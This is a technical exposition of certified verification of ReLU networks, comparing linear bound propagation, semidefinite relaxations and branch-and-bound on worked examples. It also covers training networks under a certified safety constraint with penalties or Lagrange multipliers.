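The ranges of y₁ and y₂ came from the square around the disc. The maximum of a linear function a·x on a ball of radius ε centred at zero is ε times the length of a, so the exact range of both y₁ and y₂ on the disc is from −√2 to √2. The upper line becomes ReLU(y) ≤ y/2 + √2/2, and the bound becomes x₁ + √2, which is at most 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414.

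A network with more layers needs the same step several times:

1. Start from the formula for the score in terms of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and with a lower line if its coefficient is negative. The score now has an upper bound that is linear in the inputs to that layer.
3. Substitute the weights of that layer, which gives a formula in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and repeat until only x remains.
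4. Find the maximum of this linear formula over the region.

Step 2 requires every neuron's input range, so the method first bounds each hidden neuron the same way it bounds the output.

The original method, CROWN, picks each slope α by a fixed rule. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes with gradient steps to tighten the final bound. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so the adjustment can stop at any time. LeCates and Wu (2026) report in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that α-CROWN is the basis of the top two tools in the past two editions of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers.

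No choice of slopes can improve on 2.414 in the example, because both neurons have positive output weights and so only the upper lines matter. Imposing all three sides of each triangle at once and solving the resulting linear programme would not help either. At the input (1, 0), the triangles allow z₁ and z₂ both to equal 1.207, although both are actually 1. The error comes from treating each neuron separately.

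### The semidefinite relaxation

Raghunathan and colleagues started from another description of ReLU. The equation z = ReLU(y) is equivalent to three conditions:

- z(z − y) = 0
- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ y

The equation allows only z = 0 or z = y, and the inequalities rule out the smaller of the two. These conditions still describe the neuron exactly, with no bend and no separate on/off cases, but they contain products of unknowns.

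Next, we treat each product as a separate unknown, using the matrix P = vvᵀ from the previous section. In the example, v is the list (1, x₁, x₂, z₁, z₂) and P is 5 × 5. Every condition is linear in the entries of P. The first neuron's equation becomes z₁² = z₁x₁ + z₁x₂, so one entry of P equals the sum of two others. The disc condition becomes a limit of 1 on the sum of the entries for x₁² and x₂².

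A matrix of the form vvᵀ is also positive semidefinite and has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row. Requiring rank one would make the problem as hard as the original, so the relaxation drops that requirement and keeps positive semidefiniteness. Standard solvers can solve the resulting convex problem in polynomial time. Every real run of the network still satisfies the remaining conditions, so the maximum is a certified upper bound.

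For the example, this bound is exactly 2. The following identity proves it, as anyone can check by multiplying out:

2 − z₁ − z₂ = ½[(z₁ − 1)² + (z₂ − 1)²] + ½[(z₁ − y₁)² + (z₂ − y₂)²] + (1 − x₁² − x₂²) − [z₁(z₁ − y₁) + z₂(z₂ − y₂)]

The neurons' equations make the last bracket zero. The term before it is at least zero on the disc, and squares are never negative. So 2 − z₁ − z₂ is at least zero, and g is at most 2. Each term contains products of at most two values, so it corresponds to a combination of entries of P. Because P is positive semidefinite, the combinations for the squares are not negative. The bound therefore holds for every matrix the relaxation allows. The coefficients ½, ½, 1 and −1 are the whole certificate, and the dual form that Soletskyi and Dalrymple use in training is a search for such coefficients.

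The matrix bound improves on the linear bounds because it includes a limit that the two neurons share. Since y₁² + y₂² = 2(x₁² + x₂²), the two squares add up to at most 2 on the disc, so if y₁ reaches its extreme value of √2, y₂ must be 0. The triangles leave out this limit because they bound each neuron separately, over its full range.

With only one neuron, there is no limit to share between neurons, and Raghunathan and colleagues point out that the triangle is then the tighter description. The semidefinite bound can also be loose with several neurons. On the square where x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, the true maximum of g is still 2, but the semidefinite bound is 1 + √2, or about 2.414, and the triangle bound is 3. The square limits each coordinate separately, so x₁² + x₂² can reach 2.

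### What the gap costs in accuracy

Suppose the two-neuron network now has to separate the unit circle from a circle of radius 1.3, as in the sphere problem. Subtracting the bound from its last bias certifies the inner circle. The network is too small to do well on the outer circle, but the effect of each bound is easy to calculate.

| Method | Bound on the disc | Outer circle labelled correctly |
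|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4 | 0% |
| Linear, ranges from the square | 3 | 0% |
| Linear, exact ranges | 2.414 | 12% |
| Semidefinite | 2 | 22% |

The highest score on the outer circle is 2.6, so a bound of 3 puts the whole circle below the threshold. The semidefinite bound equals the true maximum, so no bias can do better than 22 per cent for this network without mislabelling an inner point.

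Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar contrast on larger networks for handwritten digits. They tried to prove, for 1,000 test images, that changing every pixel by up to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) could not change the label. On a four-layer network trained to resist attacks, the linear programme left every image without a proof, while the semidefinite bound left 18 per cent. An attack succeeded on 9 per cent, so at most half of the 18 per cent were safe images that the bound was too loose to certify. A loose method can still work if training takes it into account. On a network trained specifically to suit the linear bound, the linear programme left 22 per cent without a proof and the semidefinite bound left 20 per cent.

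The semidefinite computation took about 25 minutes per image, and the linear one took about 5. The semidefinite computation also used extra conditions that relate the square of each hidden neuron's value to the neuron's range. Without them, it found no proof for more than 90 per cent of the images. Soletskyi and Dalrymple's relaxation does not include these conditions, so it could possibly be tightened.

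### How the bounds grow with dimension

Soletskyi and Dalrymple proved how the bounds behave in large random networks. They let the input dimension d and the hidden width h grow in a fixed ratio, and drew each weight uniformly between −1/√a and 1/√a, where a is the number of inputs to the layer. The region is either a ball of radius ε (the ℓ2 case) or a box in which every coordinate lies between −ε and ε (the ℓ∞ case).

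On the ball, the semidefinite bound is O(1 + ε), with a constant that does not depend on d. On the box, it is O(ε√d). The linear bounds, α-CROWN and the linear programme, are both Ω(εd) on either region. The semidefinite result covers any fixed number of hidden layers, while the linear result covers one hidden layer without biases.

The semidefinite result follows from lengths. A layer with weights W can lengthen a list of numbers by at most a factor ‖W‖, the spectral norm, and ReLU never lengthens anything. Soletskyi and Dalrymple show that the relaxation respects this limit at every layer. For a network with two hidden layers, the bound is therefore at most

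‖W₃‖ · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ · (length of the longest input)

plus a contribution from the biases. For large random matrices of this kind the norms settle near constants. The longest input in the ball has length ε, while the corners of the box have length ε√d, which accounts for the difference between the two regions.

The linear result comes from adding up the errors of many neurons. With ranges taken from a box, a typical hidden input y lies between about −ε√d/2 and ε√d/2. At y = 0, the upper line is ε√d/4 above the true ReLU. The positive output weights add up to about √h/4, so the total error at x = 0 is about ε√(dh)/16. For d = 40 and h = 120, the bound at x = 0 is at least 4.3ε, while the true score there is 0.

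Part of this error is avoidable when the region is a ball. The proof computes the hidden ranges from the enclosing box, as the worked example did to get 3. With exact ranges, a typical hidden input lies between −ε/√3 and ε/√3 whatever the dimension, and the same sum gives about ε√h/14. The error then grows as √d instead of d, and is about 0.8ε for d = 40. The linear bound still gets worse as the dimension rises while the semidefinite bound does not, but with exact ranges the difference on the ball is smaller than the theorem suggests.

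Soletskyi and Dalrymple also measured the gap on random and trained networks with a hidden width of 3d. They couldn't compute the true maximum for the larger networks, so they used the highest score that a projected gradient attack found. That score may be below the maximum, so their figures may overstate the gap but can't understate it. In almost all cases, α-CROWN's gap was about ten times the semidefinite gap. On the ball, the semidefinite gap hardly grew with dimension, and on the box it grew more slowly than the dimension.

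Both gaps were much wider in networks trained to 95 per cent accuracy than in random ones, probably because training enlarges the weights and so increases the product of norms above. The theorems therefore describe favourable conditions. The methods would perform worst if they were applied only after ordinary training.

### Splitting the problem

Branch and bound tightens a loose bound by dividing the problem into pieces. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) describes the usual loop. The verifier bounds the output on the current piece and discards the piece if the bound proves it safe. Otherwise, it searches the piece for a real violation and, if it finds none, splits the piece in two and returns both halves to the queue.

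The split can divide the region, or it can divide the cases of one neuron into on and off. In the two-neuron example, splitting on the first neuron works as follows:

- If the neuron is on, z₁ = y₁ exactly, and the triangle for the other neuron gives g ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.707, which is at most 2.288 on the disc.
- If the neuron is off, z₁ = 0, and the bound is 1.414.

One split reduces the overall bound from 2.414 to 2.288. Splitting the case with the higher bound again, this time on the second neuron, makes both neurons exact and lowers the bound to 2. If the verifier only needed to prove that g is at most 2.3, it could stop after one split. Methods of this kind are complete if they run long enough, because every neuron eventually has a fixed state.

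Splitting methods are limited by the number of pieces they can require. Halving a 40-dimensional region along every dimension gives 2⁴⁰ pieces, about a trillion. Splitting works well for small changes around a single image, where few neurons are unstable and the linear bounds are nearly exact even before splitting. A region that contains a whole class is much larger, and nearly every neuron can be on for some inputs in it and off for others.

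Soletskyi and Dalrymple timed α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN with splitting, on their trained networks. It took 0.4 seconds at d = 5, 106 seconds at d = 8 and 7,484 seconds, about two hours, at d = 10. It did not finish on any of the larger networks. Recomputing the semidefinite bound took 2.4 seconds at d = 10 and 163 seconds at d = 40. The comparison favours the semidefinite method, since they had trained these networks to have a good semidefinite bound. But they also tested whether several splitting verifiers could match the semidefinite bound for random networks on the box. All of the verifiers began to have difficulty at dimensions and widths of 10 to 20.

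### Putting the shared limit into linear bounds

The semidefinite relaxation uses a matrix with a row for every neuron, and the solving time grows roughly as the cube of the number of rows. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, June 2025) reports that even the best solvers become impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons. The paper's method brings the main advantage of the semidefinite bound to linear bound propagation with little extra computation.

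Since ReLU(y) = ½y + ½|y|, the sum of the outputs of n neurons with equal output weights is half the sum of their inputs, which is linear, plus half the sum of the inputs' absolute values. The absolute values can add up to nρ if each input is only known to lie between −ρ and ρ, but to at most √n·ρ if the vector of inputs lies in a ball of radius ρ. Enclosing the ball in a box therefore makes the absolute-value part of the bound up to √n times too large.

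In the worked example, the point (y₁, y₂) lies in a ball of radius √2, so |y₁| + |y₂| is at most √2 · √2 = 2, and half of that is 1. The upper bound is therefore x₁ + 1, compared with x₁ + √2 from exact ranges. The maximum of x₁ + 1 on the disc is 2, which matches the semidefinite bound but comes from a linear formula that needs no matrix.

SDP-CROWN does this for arbitrary weights. It takes the slopes from α-CROWN and replaces the constant term with one that depends on a new parameter λ ≥ 0. In the example, the constant is λ + 1/(4λ). Every positive λ gives a valid bound, and λ = ½ gives the tightest one, 1. Gradient steps can adjust λ together with the slopes. The method adds one parameter per layer, compared with n² for a full semidefinite relaxation.

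Chiu and colleagues proved that the constant is the best possible for the given slopes when the ball is centred at zero, as it is for the inner class in the sphere problem. However, the theorem covers only one layer of ReLUs whose inputs lie in a centred ball. Biases shift the centre, and the inputs to later layers are rarely centred, so the evidence for a whole network is experimental.

The largest experiment used an image classifier with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. Chiu and colleagues measured its verified accuracy on 200 test images. This is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which the method proves that no change of length up to 8/255 alters the label.

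| Method | Verified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 s |
| β-CROWN, with splitting | 5% | 289 s |
| Product of the layers' norms | 47.5% | about 1 s in total |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 s |

An attack showed that no method could exceed 72.5 per cent. The product of norms is the crude length argument from the scaling theorem, which limits the change in the score to at most ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … times the distance moved. This simple bound clearly beat α-CROWN, which shows how badly linear bounds suit a ball. The product of norms also gives exactly 2 on the two-neuron example, so that example cannot show what SDP-CROWN adds to it.

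Chiu and colleagues retrained all their networks to keep the norms small, which helps both the product of norms and SDP-CROWN. On a digit classifier small enough for a full semidefinite relaxation, the full method verified 53 per cent of images in about 18 minutes per image, while SDP-CROWN verified 32.5 per cent in 2.5 seconds per image. Their regions are also small balls around single images, which are an easier test than a ball that holds an entire class.

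### Successors in 2026

The dependence on small norms comes from the shapes the original SDP-CROWN uses to enclose a layer's transformed inputs. The layer's weights turn a ball into an ellipsoid, which may be long and thin and point in any direction. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipsoid in a ball or an axis-aligned ellipsoid, either of which can be much too wide. If the weights stretch one diagonal direction ten times as much as another, a ball that contains the result is ten times too wide in the narrow direction.

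Chiu, Zhang and colleagues removed much of this loss in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (November 2026). Their method keeps the ellipsoid as the weights produce it and adjusts the slopes freely, whereas the earlier method took them from α-CROWN. An exact treatment would need a large semidefinite condition at every step. They replace it with a stricter condition that compares each diagonal entry of a matrix with the other entries in its row, which a graphics processor can check quickly.

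On the classifier with 65,000 neurons, verified accuracy rose from 63.5 to 66.5 per cent, and to 70.5 per cent with splitting, close to the ceiling of 72.5 per cent. The improvement was much larger on five networks not trained to have small norms. On these networks, the original SDP-CROWN verified between 9 and 42 per cent of images and the new version between 37.5 and 90.5 per cent, while the product of norms verified none. Splitting raised all of these figures further, so it is still useful when the regions are small and the starting bound is already tight.

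*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) tightens the semidefinite relaxation itself by adding a constraint on the entries of its matrix. For every neuron, both z and z − y are at least zero, so the product of any two such quantities, from the same neuron or different ones, is also at least zero. The standard relaxation does not require its matrix entries to satisfy this condition. In tests on small random networks with two inputs, the tightened bound equalled the true optimum in all but two instances, whereas the standard bound became looser as the networks grew wider and deeper.

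With the extra conditions, the problem takes more computation to solve, and a standard solver ran out of memory on a toy network with 11 inputs and 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote the matrix as P = YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, which leaves far fewer unknowns. The new problem is no longer convex, so a search can stop at a point that is not the maximum. The value at that point may be below the network's true highest score, in which case it is not a valid upper bound.

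A second certificate, if found, excludes this by proving that the search reached the optimum. No wrong answer passed this check in the reported tests, but finding the certificate currently requires solving a semidefinite problem as large as the original one, so the faster search does not make the proof faster.

*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) studies relaxations that track products of up to four values rather than only two. It reports that such a relaxation is exact for one-layer networks in which each neuron shares inputs with at most one other. The two neurons in the worked example form such a pair. In the fully connected networks that Soletskyi and Dalrymple trained, every neuron in a layer shares its inputs with all the others, so the result does not apply. Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether their bound stays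 exact on larger, trained networks. During training, a tighter bound can lead to a worse classifier than a looser one.

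## Why the task is posed as a constrained minimisation of loss

Given a way to compute certified bounds, Soletskyi and Dalrymple state the training problem as

minimise L(θ), subject to max f(x) ≤ U(θ) ≤ 0

Here θ is the network's weights and biases, L(θ) is the average classification loss, and the maximum is over the region X. U(θ) is the network's certified upper bound. The first inequality holds by definition, so only the second restricts the choice of weights. Weights are feasible if they satisfy it, and the task is to find the feasible weights with the lowest loss.

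### A loose bound costs accuracy, not safety

Every feasible network is safe, but the constraint also excludes some safe networks because it applies to an upper bound on the score. Suppose a network's highest score in the region is −0.15. If the gap between that score and the bound is 0.1, the bound is −0.05 and the network qualifies. If the gap is 0.2, the bound is 0.05 and the constraint excludes the network, although it never mislabels an inner point. A looser bound therefore leaves fewer networks to choose from, and the best of them may have a higher loss.

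Requiring the safety property can greatly reduce accuracy. Soletskyi and Dalrymple also trained networks on boxes instead of spheres. For boxes, the semidefinite bound gets looser as the dimension rises. With the same property required, accuracy fell from 98.6 per cent with two inputs to 61.7 per cent with five. They suspect that the bound had become too imprecise to guide the training.

A tighter bound adds networks to the feasible set and removes none, so in principle it can only help. It can still produce a worse classifier in practice because gradient training does not always find the best network in the set.

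If U were replaced with the highest score that an attack finds, which is a lower bound on the maximum, the condition would admit every safe network but also some unsafe ones. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, point out that training makes this worse, because minimising the attack's score tends to favour networks that look better than they are only because the attack does badly on them. Training with an upper bound tends to move away from networks for which the bound is far above the true maximum, since these look worse than they are.

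### What the loss and the property give separately

Without the constraint, the problem is ordinary training. The loss depends only on the scores of the sampled examples, so it can be close to zero while the score is above 0 somewhere in the ball. This was true of the 500-dimensional network that passed a test on 20 million points.

Without the loss, the problem has trivial solutions. If every weight is zero and the last bias is −1, the score is −1 everywhere, and every bounding method certifies the network. This network satisfies the property as well as a perfect classifier would, but its accuracy is only 50 per cent.

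The loss distinguishes the two. When the classes are equally common, a constant score of −1 has an average loss of 0.81. The best constant score is 0, with a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. A network that always outputs 0 also satisfies the constraint, so the solution of the constrained problem cannot have a loss above 0.69. A training run that ends with a higher loss has done worse than a network whose output does not depend on its input.

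### The bias shift as a baseline

Subtracting U from the last bias lowers the bound to exactly 0. So as long as the bound is finite, a feasible network exists, and anyone can get one without retraining.

The shift gives the two-neuron network g an overall accuracy on the two circles of 61 per cent with the semidefinite bound, 56 per cent with the better linear bound and 50 per cent with the interval bound, which is no better than a constant score.

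A simple baseline for any method of safe training is therefore to train normally, compute the bound and subtract it. A more elaborate method is worthwhile only if it is more accurate than this baseline. Soletskyi and Dalrymple do not report the baseline for their networks, so their results do not show how much accuracy the constraint adds. The baseline is probably poor, because they found much wider gaps in trained networks than in random ones.

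Kezins and colleagues show the same trade-off in practice, although without a proof. Their guardrail classifiers give toxic prompts high scores, so lowering the threshold is equivalent to lowering the bias. They lowered the threshold until the classifiers caught all 100 toxic prompts in a test set that also contained 100 harmless ones. For the BERT classifier, the threshold fell from 0.48 to 0.13, accuracy from 90 to 70.5 per cent, and the number of harmless prompts classified correctly from 94 to 41. For GPT-2, the threshold fell from 0.37 to 0.15, accuracy from 80 to 58.5 per cent, and the number of harmless prompts classified correctly from 75 to 17.

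To do better than a shift, training has to raise the scores of outer points relative to the bound. Rescaling the scores does not do this. Multiplying the last layer's weights and bias by 10 multiplies both the scores and the bound by 10, so no label changes and an infeasible network stays infeasible.

### A network with an exact constraint

For Gilmer's network with squared activations, the constrained problem has no gap. The network's score is Σαᵢzᵢ² − 1 up to a positive scale factor, where z is the rotated input, and both classes are safe exactly when every α lies between 0.592 and 1. For example, setting every α to 0.8 gives a score of −0.2 everywhere on the inner sphere and 0.352 everywhere on the outer one.

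Training can move a network out of such a state. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this in 500 dimensions in *Adversarial Spheres*, an earlier version of their paper on the spheres. They started training from weights for which every α was in the correct range. The network made no mistakes, giving inner points a probability of 0.0016 of being outer and outer points a probability of 0.9994. But the cross-entropy loss was not quite zero, so the training algorithm could still reduce it. As training continued, the average loss fell while the worst-case loss rose rapidly. After 1,000 steps, an attack could find errors again.

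On a typical inner point, the 500 squares zᵢ² are all small and add up to 1, so the score is close to the average α minus 1. Suppose every α is 0.8 and one rises to 1.2. The average rises only to 0.8008, and the score at a typical inner point goes from −0.2 to −0.1992, but the highest score on the sphere goes from −0.2 to +0.2. Fewer than one inner point in 10⁷⁰ is now on the wrong side, so the average loss barely changes, and it falls if the same training step also slightly improves the typical scores.

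Gilmer and colleagues report that the number of α's outside the correct range in this run grew at about the same rate as the worst-case loss, but they do not give the number. The count of 325 wrong α's is for the separate run on a million fixed examples, although *Adversarial Spheres* gives 394 for that run.

The constraint would prevent this drift. After each training step, one could reset any α above 1 to 1 and any α below 0.592 to 0.592. ReLU networks have no such short list of numbers to check, so their constraint has to use a certified bound.

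### Why training first and verifying later fails

Soletskyi and Dalrymple report that the obvious alternative, training until the network is safe and proving it afterwards, does not work on the spheres. When a classifier did become both perfect and safe, its weight matrices had such large norms that no incomplete verifier, linear or semidefinite, could certify it. The only remaining option was to split on all the neurons.

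The bound is the true maximum plus the gap, so a safe network gets a certificate only if its gap is no larger than the distance from its highest score to the threshold. Large weights reduce the loss by pushing the highest inner scores and the outer scores further apart, but they also widen the gap. Raghunathan and colleagues made the same observation about their bound. Ordinary training makes the scores on training examples large in the right direction, but nothing in the loss keeps the rest of the bound small.

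The large scores in such a network also come partly from large positive and negative terms that cancel. Bounds based on the norms of the layers add up the sizes of these terms without accounting for the cancellation, so two networks with nearly identical scores can have very different bounds. Including the bound in the training problem steers training towards a network whose scores are easy to bound.

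Verifying a network after training works better when the input regions are small. The later semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues gave useful guarantees on three networks trained without it, but only for small changes to single images.

### Constraints and fixed penalties

One way to put the bound into training is to add it to the loss as a fixed penalty, multiplied by a weight chosen in advance. Raghunathan and colleagues did this in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, where they trained a network with one hidden layer to read handwritten digits. The network misclassified 4.2 per cent of ordinary test images, and they proved that changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could not raise the error rate above 35 per cent. A penalty suited their aim, which was to certify as many images as possible rather than to reach a required number.

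Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (*Position*, 2025) argue that a fixed penalty is the wrong default when a requirement has a definite limit. The penalised problem may not have the same solution as the constrained one, and finding a suitable weight can take many full training runs. A penalty also makes it easy to relax a requirement unnoticed, because lowering the weight looks like routine tuning, while changing "at most 0" to "at most 0.5" plainly changes the requirement.

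Their example for the first objection has one variable x between 0 and π/2. The loss is cos x, and the constraint is that sin x must be at most some level, say 0.5. The loss falls as x increases, so the best allowed point is the largest x that satisfies the constraint. That is x = 0.524, where the loss is 0.866. The penalised version minimises

cos x + c·sin x

for a fixed weight c. This function curves downwards over the whole range, so its lowest point is always at one end. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x = 1 and the constraint fails. If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where the constraint holds with room to spare but the loss is 1. At c = 1 the two ends tie. No weight gives the right answer, including the theoretically correct multiplier for this constraint, 0.577.

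The usual alternative is to let the weight change during training. In the sphere problem, the method would minimise L + λU for the current multiplier λ and, after each step, replace λ with

max(0, λ + ηU)

where η is a step size. While U is above 0, the multiplier grows and the constraint counts for more. Once U is below 0, the multiplier shrinks and the loss counts for more. A fixed penalty is the special case η = 0.

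Ramirez and colleagues compared a penalty with a multiplier on a small classification task with 400 points in the plane. The constraint required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70 per cent. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as penalty weights and as step sizes for the multiplier. No penalty weight brought the average within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest gave averages between 50 and 54 per cent, and the six largest gave 75 per cent or more. With the multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes hit the target. The other five were zero or too small for the multiplier to grow in time. Accuracy at the target was 84 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the closest penalised solution.

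The multiplier settled at 1.83, and the nearest penalty weights in the test were 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between them might well find a weight that works. So the experiment mainly shows that many step sizes work, whereas only a narrow range of penalty weights would. In another of their experiments, on reducing the number of active weights in a network, finding a suitable penalty weight took seven training runs. Updating a multiplier added a computational overhead of about 5 per cent per run in the first task and under 2 per cent in the second.

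The multiplier method also has trouble with the cosine example, where the simple update above makes x oscillate or get stuck at an end of the range. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the updates. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) shows that this damping is equivalent to adding a squared penalty on the violation. Soletskyi and Dalrymple use the same combination of a multiplier and a squared penalty.

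### A convex case

Fixed penalties are better justified when the problem is convex. Ramirez and colleagues prove that if the loss and the constraint are convex and a correct multiplier exists, then with that multiplier as the fixed weight, the solution to the constrained problem also minimises the penalised one.

Safe training of a ReLU network is not convex. For example, take one input x between −1 and 1 and the score

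f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.6·ReLU(2x)

This score is 0 for negative x and −0.2x for positive x, so it never exceeds 0. Swapping the two hidden neurons gives a second set of weights with exactly the same scores. If the feasible set were convex, the average of the two sets of weights would also be safe. But the average has input weights of 1.5 and output weights of 0.2 for both neurons, so its score for positive x is 0.6x, which exceeds 0. The average is therefore unsafe, and the feasible set is not convex.

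In the guardrail classifiers of Kezins and colleagues, training the head is a convex problem if the backbone is frozen and the box around the toxic prompts is fixed. Each prompt then always has the same representation, and only the head's weights w and bias b are trained. Toxic prompts should score high, so z_min, the lowest score z in the box, must be above some level s. If two heads satisfy this condition, so does their average, because its score at every point in the box is the average of two numbers above s. The cross-entropy loss is also convex in w and b.

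An example shows what this kind of training could gain over a bias shift. Take the earlier head with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, and the box from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 2 in the second. Its z_min is −0.5, but a threshold of 0.5 requires z_min to be above 0. Suppose a harmless prompt lies at (0.2, 0), which the head labels correctly with z = −0.1.

- Raising b by 0.6 lifts z_min to 0.1, but it also lifts the harmless prompt to 0.5, which is now on the wrong side.
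- Changing the head to w = (2, 0) and b = −1.9 gives the same z_min of 0.1, and the harmless prompt has z = −1.5.

The second head works better because it does not use the second coordinate, which varies a lot among toxic prompts and lowers z_min. A fixed penalty favours such heads. If mᵢ is the middle of the box in coordinate i and rᵢ is half its width, then

z_min = Σwᵢmᵢ + b − Σrᵢ|wᵢ|

so penalising a low z_min includes a charge on each weight in proportion to the width of the box in that coordinate. A correct penalty weight exists whenever a best head exists, because some head always satisfies the condition with room to spare (all weights zero and a large b). But its value depends on the data, and finding it takes about as much work as solving the constrained problem. Kezins and colleagues only checked finished heads and did not train any under this condition. If the backbone were trained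 as well, the representations and the box would move, and the problem would no longer be convex.

### Experience with deep networks

Results for multipliers in deep learning are mixed. *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, 2020) compares multipliers that change during training with penalty weights fixed at 1. In one test, networks predicted which customers would take up a bank's offer, and the constraint was that the rate of positive predictions should not depend on age. Without the constraint, the difference in rates was 0.45 and accuracy was 82.6 per cent. With the fixed weight, the difference was still 0.45 and accuracy was 77.4 per cent. With a multiplier, the difference was 0.12 and accuracy was 81.4 per cent. Multipliers also reduced violations in most of the other tests, including predictions for power grids and gas networks. But the paper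 uses an arbitrary weight of 1 without tuning it, so the comparison favours multipliers more than it should.

Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017), in *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*, got the opposite result when they trained a network to estimate the positions of 17 body joints from a photograph, with constraints on how the joints could lie relative to each other. They could enforce the constraints exactly even with a very large number of weights, but squared penalties gave better estimates and took much less computation. They attributed this to the constraints for different photographs, which often overlapped or slightly contradicted each other and made the equations at each step unstable.

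*Constrained Deep Networks* (Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues, 2019) reports similar instability. In one test, a network had to outline the darker of two circles in an image, given only limits on the circle's size and position. On a scale where 1 means a perfect outline, the network scored 0.005 with standard multipliers, meaning it had learned essentially nothing. It scored 0.798 with a variant that counts only violations.

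These failures are probably weak evidence about the sphere problem. Both studies imposed separate constraints on every training image, and many of the constraints competed with each other. Soletskyi and Dalrymple's safety condition limits a single number, and a bias shift can always satisfy it. Ramirez and colleagues also note that constraints that depend on data are noisy when each training step uses a small batch, and that they may hold on the training data but fail on new inputs. The bound U has neither problem because it depends only on the weights and the region.

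The best results in Kervadec's tests came from a log-barrier, which scored 0.945 on the circles. For the sphere problem, a standard log-barrier would add

−(1/t)·log(−U)

to the loss, where t is a positive number that increases during training. The term grows without limit as U approaches 0 from below, so it pushes back before the constraint is broken. An ordinary penalty has no effect until afterwards. The drawback is that the logarithm exists only when U is negative, so training has to start from a feasible network. According to Kervadec and colleagues, finding one is usually a hard problem in itself, and they replaced part of the curve with a straight line to avoid it. In the sphere problem it is easy: subtracting slightly more than U from the last bias of any network gives a feasible starting point.

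### How large a penalty the sphere problem needs

The bias shift also resolves much of the argument about penalties for this problem. Lowering every score by t raises the loss of each outer point by less than t and lowers the loss of each inner point. Since outer points are half the data, the average loss rises by less than t/2, while U falls by exactly t. How this affects the penalised loss depends on the form of the penalty.

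The weighted sum L + cU has no minimum if the weight c is ½ or more, because lowering the bias always reduces the penalty by more than it raises the loss. Training would therefore push every score down without limit. If c is smaller, the sum can reach a minimum only where the rise in the loss exactly balances the fall in the penalty, which requires the network to give outer points an average probability of at least 2c of being inner. A weight of 0.1 therefore forces an average probability of at least 20 per cent on the wrong label, and still does not determine whether U ends up above or below 0. Ramirez and colleagues criticise this kind of penalty, and their criticism is right here.

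By contrast, the objective L + c·max(0, U) penalises only the violation, so lowering the bound U below 0 brings no further benefit. If c is at least ½, subtracting U from the last bias improves any network with U above 0, because the penalty falls by at least U/2 and the loss rises by less. Every minimum of the penalised problem is therefore feasible and also solves the constrained problem. A fixed weight of ½ is enough, whatever the dimension or the size of the network. Similarly, in the cosine example, penalising only the amount by which sin x exceeds 0.5 gives the right answer for any weight above 1.73. Ramirez and colleagues exclude penalties on violations from their criticism and count them as a legitimate way to solve constrained problems.

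Squared penalties are smoother and easier to minimise, but they leave a small violation. With L + ρ·max(0, U)², the bound U can be as high as 1/(4ρ) at a minimum, which is 0.025 for ρ = 10. *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026) argues that, in general, moderate penalty weights work well when the correct multipliers are small, while very large weights cause numerical instability. Its theory assumes more data than parameters, an assumption that often fails in deep learning, but in the sphere problem the correct multiplier cannot exceed ½.

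Real training stops near a minimum rather than exactly at one, so no penalty or multiplier guarantees that U is at most 0 at the end. *CG4AI* (2026) repeats the standard warning that penalties cannot guarantee feasibility. The theory it cites for multipliers guarantees only nearly feasible and nearly optimal solutions, and only for networks with many more weights than the task needs. A nearly feasible solution is not enough for a proof, but if training ends with U at 0.02, subtracting 0.02 from the last bias makes the network feasible and raises the average loss by less than 0.01. This final correction adds little loss when U is small, but it is a poor substitute for safe training when U is large.

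So for the spheres, the essential step is to include the certified bound in training with a limit of 0. Whether a multiplier or a penalty on the violation enforces that limit matters less, and Soletskyi and Dalrymple do not compare the two. Another reason they used multipliers is that computing U(θ) exactly requires solving a semidefinite problem for every new set of weights. Their method solves that problem gradually during training, with a matrix of multipliers for its conditions. They still had to tune the method, and used an automated search to choose five settings, two of which were penalty strengths.

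## Training with a semidefinite bound, step by step

Solving the semidefinite problem exactly after every weight change would be far too slow. For the largest network that Soletskyi and Dalrymple trained, one exact solution took 163 seconds, so 10,000 weight changes would take about 19 days. Stopping each solution early would not help. The relaxation is a maximisation, so a search that stops early gives a value below the maximum, which is not an upper bound.

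Soletskyi and Dalrymple therefore work with the dual problem, a minimisation with the same answer. Every candidate solution that meets its one condition gives a valid upper bound, even if it is far from the best, so training can improve the weights and the proof at the same time.

### The dual problem

Write ⟨A, B⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries of two matrices. The relaxation is then

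maximise ⟨C, P⟩ + b₃, subject to ⟨Aᵢ, P⟩ = aᵢ for i = 1, …, m, with P positive semidefinite

The matrix C holds the last layer's weights, b₃ is the last bias, and each Aᵢ expresses one condition on P. These conditions contain the weights and biases of the hidden layers. An inequality fits the same form if P has an extra non-negative entry equal to the difference between the inequality's two sides.

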